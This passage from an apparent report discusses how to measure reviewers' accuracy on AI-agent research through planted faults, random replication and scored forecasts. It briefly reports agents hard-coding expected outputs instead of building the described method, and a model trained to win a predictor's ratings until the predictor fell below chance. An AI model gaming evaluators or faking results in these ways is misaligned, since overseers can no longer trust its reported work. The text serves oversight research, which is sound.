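The researchers describe this as 14 times as many errors, but the ratio is very unstable because the four people without the AI auditor found only one planted error between them. If they had found two, the ratio would have been seven. With groups this small, even the clearest possible result, in which everyone in one group beats everyone in the other, would occur by chance one time in 35.

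The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the trace from the benefit of AI help, because one group had both and the other had neither. A reviewer in a company could probably run a coding agent on the paper and the code, which nobody in this study did. A third group with AI but no trace would have shown how much the trace adds.

Even the better group found only about a tenth of the 36 errors in its hour. Most of the problems that both groups reported did not match a planted error. These were not necessarily false alarms, because an AI system had done the research and the paper may well have contained real flaws that nobody had planted. Finding those did not raise a group's score.

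The more serious limitation, which applies to both experiments, is that the researchers made the errors by changing what the report claimed while leaving the code and logs as they were. Each error therefore contradicted the code or logs, and an auditor could find it by comparing them with the report. Agents do make mistakes of this kind, such as reporting numbers that don't match their logs. But if the code leaks test data into training and the report accurately gives the resulting score, the report may not contradict the code or logs. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that their results measure how well auditors detect errors in traces, not whether the science is correct.

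Their own genetics study contained a flaw that was also in the record. In one round of research, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are copies descended from the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes beginning with "CD" counted as one family. This makes no biological sense, and it undermined that round's conclusion. A later audit exposed the mistake, so auditors can find such flaws, but neither experiment measured how often they do.

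### Planting errors in reviewers' ordinary work

The Boston hospital study is the best model for planting errors in a laboratory that reviews agent-run experiments. The radiologists had agreed in advance to receive planted cases, so nobody deceived them about the programme as a whole. The researchers invented names, birth dates and record numbers for the planted patients, and kept the resulting reports out of the official records. Evans and colleagues found this laborious, but suggest that hospitals could use it routinely to assess radiologists.

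A laboratory should start from faults that agents have made, and plant most of them before the experiment runs. For instance, it could copy 5% of the test examples into the training data before an agent carries out the study. The logs, plots and conclusions would then be consistent with each other but wrong, a case the DiscoveryAgent experiments left out. Each planted fault requires a full run, and someone has to check that the agent did not notice and repair it. Reviewers could also recognise a planted study from odd file dates or suspicious changes in the code history, so the laboratory would have to disguise these, as the hospital disguised its patient records.

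The laboratory should also run some of the same studies without the fault, check them carefully, and send them to other reviewers. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. For this reason, Evans and colleagues planted as many healthy cases as cancers, which let them measure false alarms as well as misses.

Planted studies should be few and unmarked, so that reviewers behave as they normally do. But a low rate limits what the laboratory can learn about any one reviewer. A reviewer who judges five studies a week judges about 250 a year, of which ten have a planted fault if the rate is 4%. If the reviewer finds seven of the ten, the estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. If ten such reviewers together found 70 of 100, the interval would be about 60% to 79%. A laboratory could therefore measure its review team's sensitivity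 within a year, but would need several years to compare individuals, and by then the agents and their typical faults would have changed.

Reviewers should record a verdict and a confidence level, then learn the answer at once. In Boston, the radiologists were told that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report. This protected the official records, but the radiologists who missed a cancer, and so had the most to learn, got no immediate feedback. A laboratory that wants its reviewers to improve should tell them about every planted fault, show them where it was, and let them examine the trace while they still remember why the study looked convincing.

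Finally, the laboratory has to withdraw the planted study before anyone relies on it. A person could do harm by acting on it, but the greater danger may come from other agents. DiscoveryAgent, for example, adds the findings of each round to a shared memory and uses them to choose its next hypothesis. A planted result that entered such a memory could influence later experiments within hours, and deleting the original would not undo that. Planted studies should therefore stay outside any memory that working agents can read. The laboratory should also hold back every approved study until an automatic check confirms that it isn't on a private list of planted studies.

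### Faults that nobody thought to plant

The main objection to these tests is that reviewers will become good at finding the faults their testers thought of. A reviewer who sees leaked test data every few months will learn to look for it and will score higher, but may be no better at noticing a problem that nobody in the laboratory has recognised yet. They may even get worse at this if they spend their time checking for familiar faults. The laboratory would see its reviewers' measured sensitivity improve and could wrongly conclude that it was approving fewer bad results.

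A past case supports the objection. Nobody in 2020 could have planted the mistakes behind OpenAI's advice on how large to make language models, because the field took four years to identify them. The people who plant errors may also share blind spots with the people who look for them, as two reviewers can. Language models that invent errors may share blind spots with the agents under review.

The score also depends largely on which faults are planted. Queen and colleagues discarded the easy errors, and their reviewers would surely have found a larger share with those included. A sensitivity of 70% on planted faults would apply to real faults only if both kinds were about equally hard to find, and the laboratory can't check this for faults it has never discovered. Comparisons are safer than absolute figures. If reviewers with the trace find many more planted faults than reviewers without it,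 the trace is probably useful even if both scores are too high.

A laboratory can partly measure how narrow its reviewers' skill has become. It could divide its planted errors into types and tell reviewers about only some of the types. If reviewers then found 80% of the errors of familiar types and 40% of the rest, the 40% would better predict how well they would handle a new problem. Even that figure may be too optimistic, because somebody was able to think of every planted error. An unfamiliar type also stops being useful for this test once reviewers are told about it.

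The collection also needs regular additions of faults that the laboratory did not invent. When a replication fails, or a model trained on an approved result performs worse than expected, the laboratory can recreate the fault and plant it in new studies. Reviewers would then practise on faults that an earlier review had missed. The Boston researchers did something similar when they included mammograms that radiologists had originally reported as clear, although a cancer was visible in hindsight. The laboratory could add these faults only slowly, because it has to discover them first. It should also remove old faults when newer agents stop making them, or the reviewers' scores will go out of date, as the Dutch targets based on film did.

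Planted faults also can't show how many of the ordinary studies are flawed, which reviewers need to know to state the right confidence. Suppose a reviewer rejects 70% of flawed studies and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If 5% of the studies that agents submit are flawed, then out of 1,000 studies the reviewer will approve 15 flawed ones and 855 sound ones, and should be about 98% confident in each approval on average. If 30% are flawed, the reviewer will approve 90 flawed studies and 630 sound ones, and should be 87.5% confident. The reviewer would get the same score on planted faults in both cases, so the laboratory has to investigate some studies without planted faults to find out which case applies.

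## Random replication and scored predictions

A company that wants to know how many of its approved studies are wrong has to replicate some of them. For every claim, the reviewer first records the probability that it will pass a stated test by a stated date. The company then picks a random sample of claims, including some that the reviewer rejected, pays someone to replicate them in full, and scores the predictions against the results. Most claims will never be tested, but the company can use the random sample to estimate how accurate the reviewer's predictions are across all of them.

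The test has to be specific. A reviewer might give an 85% chance to the claim that a new optimiser trains a model of one billion parameters at least 1.2 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, averaged over three runs, with a result due by 1 March. Without that detail, people can argue afterwards about whether the claim held. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate findings from 164 papers. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of 13 common criteria for success they applied. A reviewer who had given every paper a 75% chance of replicating would look well calibrated under the criterion that produced the highest share and far too confident under the one that produced the lowest.

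Each prediction has a due date, so it cannot stay open indefinitely and count as correct in the meantime. Reviewers have no reason to misstate their probabilities, because they get the best Brier score on average by reporting what they believe.

### Why the sample must be random and include rejected claims

If the company chose claims to replicate because they looked doubtful, mattered most or took few resources to test, it would get a failure rate for an unusual group of claims. If it tested only approved claims, it would have the reverse of the screening programmes' partial verification problem, because it would learn nothing about the claims its reviewers rejected. It could replicate rejected claims too, since doing so harms nobody, unlike an unnecessary biopsy.

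In this invented example, a reviewer has judged 1,000 claims, and the company replicates 40 from each group.

| | Claims | Replicated | Failed | Estimated wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 40 | 6 | 120 |
| Rejected | 200 | 40 | 24 | 120 |

The reviewer rejected about 120 of the 240 wrong claims, a sensitivity of 50%. From the first row alone, the company would know that 15% of approvals were wrong, but not whether the reviewer was catching most errors or few. The second row also shows that 16 of the 40 rejected claims in the sample passed, so the reviewer probably turned down about 80 sound results. The company has to scale each group up to its full size before combining them. If it counted only the failures in the sample, it would find that the reviewer had rejected 24 of 30 and would estimate sensitivity at 80%.

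The same reasoning applies to AI reviewers. The AI reviewing tools that Kirgis and colleagues tried rejected both of the agents' papers, as the human experts did. Neither paper deserved acceptance, so the result doesn't show whether the tools can tell good papers from bad ones or just reject everything.

A random sample can also stop being random if some of the selected papers are never tested. Tyner and colleagues drew their papers at random, and 1,500 were eligible for replication. But teams started work on only 198, depending on their interest, skills and resources, and finished 164. Psychology made up 24.6% of the eligible papers and 35.4% of the completed ones. Likewise, if a company quietly skips expensive replications, its failure rate will cover only claims that are cheap to replicate. It could instead sample the expensive claims at a lower rate, set in advance, and give each one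 more weight when calculating the failure rate.

### What 50 replications can show

Suppose a reviewer assigns a 95% probability to each claim they approve, but only 85% of those claims hold. The company replicates 50 of the approved claims at random and raises an alarm if six or more fail. If 95% of the claims held, the company would expect 2.5 failures and have about a 4% chance of raising the alarm. At the actual rate of 85%, it should expect 7.5 failures and has a 78% chance of raising the alarm.

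| Share of claims that hold | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 95% | 4% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 85% | 78% |
| 80% | 95% |

The test detects severe overconfidence well but often misses milder overconfidence. It is much weaker if the company divides its replications among several reviewers. With 20 replications and an alarm at four failures, the chance of catching the reviewer who is right 85% of the time falls to 35%. With 100 replications and an alarm at ten failures, it rises to 94%. When reviewers give different probabilities to different claims, as they will in practice, the company can add up the stated chances of failure and compare the total with the number of failures.

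These figures assume that the replications are reliable. If replications wrongly fail 5% of sound claims, a reviewer whose approved claims are true 95% of the time will see almost 10% of them fail, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 4% to 36%. Reviewers are predicting replication results, so they need to know how often replications are wrong and allow for that in their predictions.

The full verdict takes a year if the company starts five replications a month and each takes three months, because the last five begin at the start of the tenth month. The alarm can go off earlier, as soon as the sixth failure comes in. For the overconfident reviewer, there is a 57% chance that this will happen within ten months.

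AI agents can improve a lot in ten months. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose and interpret experiments by comparing the computing time they need to reach a given result with the time a human expert needs. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months. The agents whose work the company sampled in January will probably be out of use by the time it can judge their reviewer.

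Most of this delay is avoidable, however. Fifty replications cost about the same whether the company spreads them over ten months or starts them all at once, and starting them all at once gives it an answer after three months. It would need more computing power and more people during those months. But a company with a fixed budget for replication would do better to spend much of it just after a new agent arrives than to spread it evenly over the year.

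### How well people predict replication

If reviewers can't tell which claims will hold up, the best they can do is give every claim the same probability. Most of the evidence on whether people can do better comes from the social sciences, where researchers have been betting on one another's findings for more than a decade.

In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so a contract's price can be read as the probability of replication. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early markets. Across those markets, prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, and traders overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points on average. A survey of the same people did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.56.

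Chandrashekar and colleagues ran their own prediction markets on 28 classic experiments in psychology and decision-making. Prices implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69, so the prices had some predictive value, but it is hard to say how much. They conclude that forecasts complement replications but can't replace them.

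The largest test of this kind was SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues describe two ways of collecting forecasts on 3,000 papers, one using surveys and markets and the other using structured group discussions. The markets were right about 73% of the replications, and the groups were right about 68%. With both methods, a paper that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that did not in about 76% of such pairs.

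Only 37 replications, covering about 1% of the papers, were available to check those forecasts. With so few, the true accuracy behind a measured 73% could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 86%. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports higher success rates, 76% and 78%, but these are for the measure on which each method did best.

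Automated systems did worse at first. Rajtmajer and colleagues report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that three systems built for SCORE could imitate human forecasts to some extent but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds. In the first, none of the ten teams beat 0.25, the Brier score anyone can get by answering 50% every time. In the second, all 15 teams beat it. Claims they rated in the top fifth replicated 78% of the time, and those in the bottom fifth 33% of the time. In the third round, only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25.

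Even the second round's results may overstate the teams' accuracy, because they count each team's best model, which nobody could have identified beforehand. The Center for Open Science wants models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone relies on them to evaluate research.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

AI researchers seem to find their own field hard to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 experts in natural language processing pairs of competing ideas from recent papers and asked which had worked better. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 64.4% of the same pairs and on 77% of a larger set. Without that training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models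 of the time also did no better than chance.

Newer models do better without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing a machine-learning program, asked five models to predict the effect of each change, and compared the predictions with the actual results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. All five models underestimated large effects. Accuracy also varied a great deal by task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variation on one task and 2% on another, so a forecaster's accuracy on one kind of experiment is a poor guide to its accuracy on the next. The models weren't noticeably more optimistic about their own ideas than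 about other models' ideas.

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the same experiment can give a different score each time. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this unavoidable error by running 24 experiments nine times each. They then had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and found that the best closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest achievable error. The strongest human experts in their study began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A reviewer who sees a small gain from a single run therefore has good reason to give a low probability that it will replicate.

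None of these studies tested the task a reviewer does. The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues spent about nine minutes on each pair and saw only descriptions of the ideas, whereas a reviewer can read the results, the code and the trace. Reviewers can probably do better than the experts' chance-level accuracy, but nobody has measured by how much.

There is also some evidence that people can tell which results they can predict. *SciPredict* (2026) asked experts and models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts were right only about 20% of the time, roughly the same as the models. But they were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable, while the models showed no such ability. This is more encouraging than Kahneman and Klein's view of confidence, and it suggests that a reviewer's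 stated probabilities could be useful even if the reviewer often cannot predict the result.

Forecasts can also make a random sample more informative, though they can't replace it. Suppose an AI model gives 1,000 approved claims an average probability of 92%, and the company replicates a random 50 of them. If the model gave those 50 an average of 90% but only 84% held, its forecasts are six points too high, and a better estimate for all 1,000 is 86%. At best, this correction is equivalent to multiplying the number of replications by 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. With the early markets' correlation of 0.58, 50 replications would be worth about 75, and with 0.43 they would be worth about 61.

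### Early substitutes for the final outcome

A company could test the claim on a smaller model, a second model or a new dataset and give the reviewer the result within days, instead of waiting months for a full replication. Medical researchers use similar substitutes, such as counting the cancers found at screening before the interval cancers are known.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows how such a substitute can mislead. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week, and the agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which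 the agents had not worked on, so a careful reviewer would have had good grounds for confidence. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

This was one trial of one method, and Anthropic thinks the trial's simple scoring may partly explain the poor result. In August, Anthropic reported better results from a later project, in which agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic acknowledges that even these tests are substitutes. It did not check whether the improvements survive the extensive further training that a model in real use would normally go through.

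How well a small experiment predicts a large one depends partly on its design. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to test whether small models rank sets of training data in the same order as large ones. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates and above 0.92 with much lower ones. Discovering this still required training the large models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that small experiments alone can never establish that their results carry over to a larger scale.

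An inaccurate substitute for full replication can hide a reviewer's overconfidence. Suppose a quick test passes 95% of the claims that would survive full replication, but also 60% of those that would not. If a reviewer says 95% of claims will hold and only 85% do, about 90% will pass the quick test. Fifty quick tests then have a 41% chance of detecting this overconfidence, compared with 78% for 50 full replications. The chance of wrongly judging a well-calibrated reviewer overconfident also rises, from 4% to 12%.

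The company can correct for this if it runs the quick test on every claim that it also replicates in full. In this example, it would learn that a claim that passes has about a 90% chance of holding, and one that fails has about a 41% chance. A pass should therefore barely change the reviewer's confidence, since 85% of all claims hold anyway, but a failure should change it a lot. For quick attempts to reproduce conference papers, a pass is more informative than a failure, because these attempts often fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. A company has to measure which pattern applies to its own tests, and measure it again if agents start choosing methods because those methods do well on the quick test.

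### Who should replicate, and at what cost

In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, an attempt at a research problem cost $282 on average with Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including computing. Fifty attempts would cost about $14,000 with Claude or $456,000 with experts. These were attempts to solve a new problem within 40 hours on one processor, not replications, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of replication. Computing can easily cost more than labour. SAI estimated a median computing cost of $8,900 for rerunning a leading conference paper. At that price, the computing for 50 papers would cost $445,000, and a random sample would probably include a few that cost far more.

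Agents will have to do most of this work if the sample is to be large enough, but they need close supervision. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to recreate a chart that had been removed from a paper. They point out that a paper always leaves out some of what its authors did, so whoever replicates it has to fill the gaps. The agent they trained for the task was more likely than leading general models to build the mechanism a paper described instead of hard-coding the expected output. A company that used an ordinary coding agent could therefore count some hard-coded results as successful replications.

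The replicator should not be the agent that produced the result, and preferably not the same model either. It should write its own code from a description of the method, so that it doesn't copy a bug the replication is meant to find. This makes it more likely that a correct result will fail to replicate, since the replicator may guess a missing detail wrongly. A person should therefore compare the two versions of the code after every failure, and inspect a random share of the passes. Neither the replicator nor that person should know the probability the reviewer gave.

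### When the agents change

A reviewer's calibration is specific to the agent whose work they review. A similar problem appeared in the third round of the replication competition, when the source of the claims changed. The claims in the first two rounds all came from SCORE, and 52% and 55% of them replicated. The claims in the third round came from a project on health behaviour, and only 46% replicated. The highest forecasts were much too high this time. The Center for Open Science suspects that teams had anchored on the earlier rates, although 41 claims are too few to be sure.

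This kind of error is easy to correct once the new rate is known. If a team expected 55% of claims to replicate and gave one claim a 70% chance, it put that claim's odds at about 1.9 times the usual odds. With a rate of 46%, the same evidence supports a probability of 62%. A reviewer could make the same adjustment for a new agent that makes more or fewer mistakes, as long as the signs of a mistake stay the same.

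The signs may change. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to predict how much a proposed change would improve the training of a language model, and trained a second model to make proposals that the first would rate highly. Early on, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end of training, this had fallen to 37%, worse than chance, because the second model had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. When Lin and colleagues regularly gave the predictor the results of real experiments on the latest proposals, it was still right 61% of the time at the end.

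This is an extreme case, because the second model was trained specifically to get favorable predictions from the predictor. An agent that a company buys or upgrades has not been trained on that company's reviewers. But a company that trained its agents on its reviewers' approvals would be doing much the same thing, and could expect the approvals to become less informative.

Lin and colleagues also found that testing the most highly rated proposals improved the final results much more than testing random ones. Those tests were meant to correct the predictor, so the finding is compatible with using random replication to measure accuracy. A company will want to replicate both the claims its reviewers are surest of and a random sample of claims, but only the random sample should count towards a reviewer's measured calibration.

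Old results still have some value after an agent is replaced. Suppose 8 of 50 replications failed with the old agent and none of the first ten failed with the new one. Those ten passes don't show that the new agent makes no mistakes, because there would be a 17% chance of them even if nothing had changed. Pooling all 60 results would wrongly treat the two agents as the same. One compromise is to count each old replication as a fifth of a new one. The old record then becomes 1.6 failures in ten, and the combined estimate is 1.6 in 20, or 8%. The right discount depends on how much the failure rate changed when earlier agents were replaced, so the company will have to guess it the first few times.

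A company can also ask the new agent to investigate questions that earlier replications have settled. Reviewers who judge this work get feedback the same day because the answers are known. The company has to keep those answers out of the agent's training data, any memory it shares with other agents, and anything else it can access. Otherwise the agent may repeat the known answers, and its studies of these questions will look more reliable than its work on open ones.
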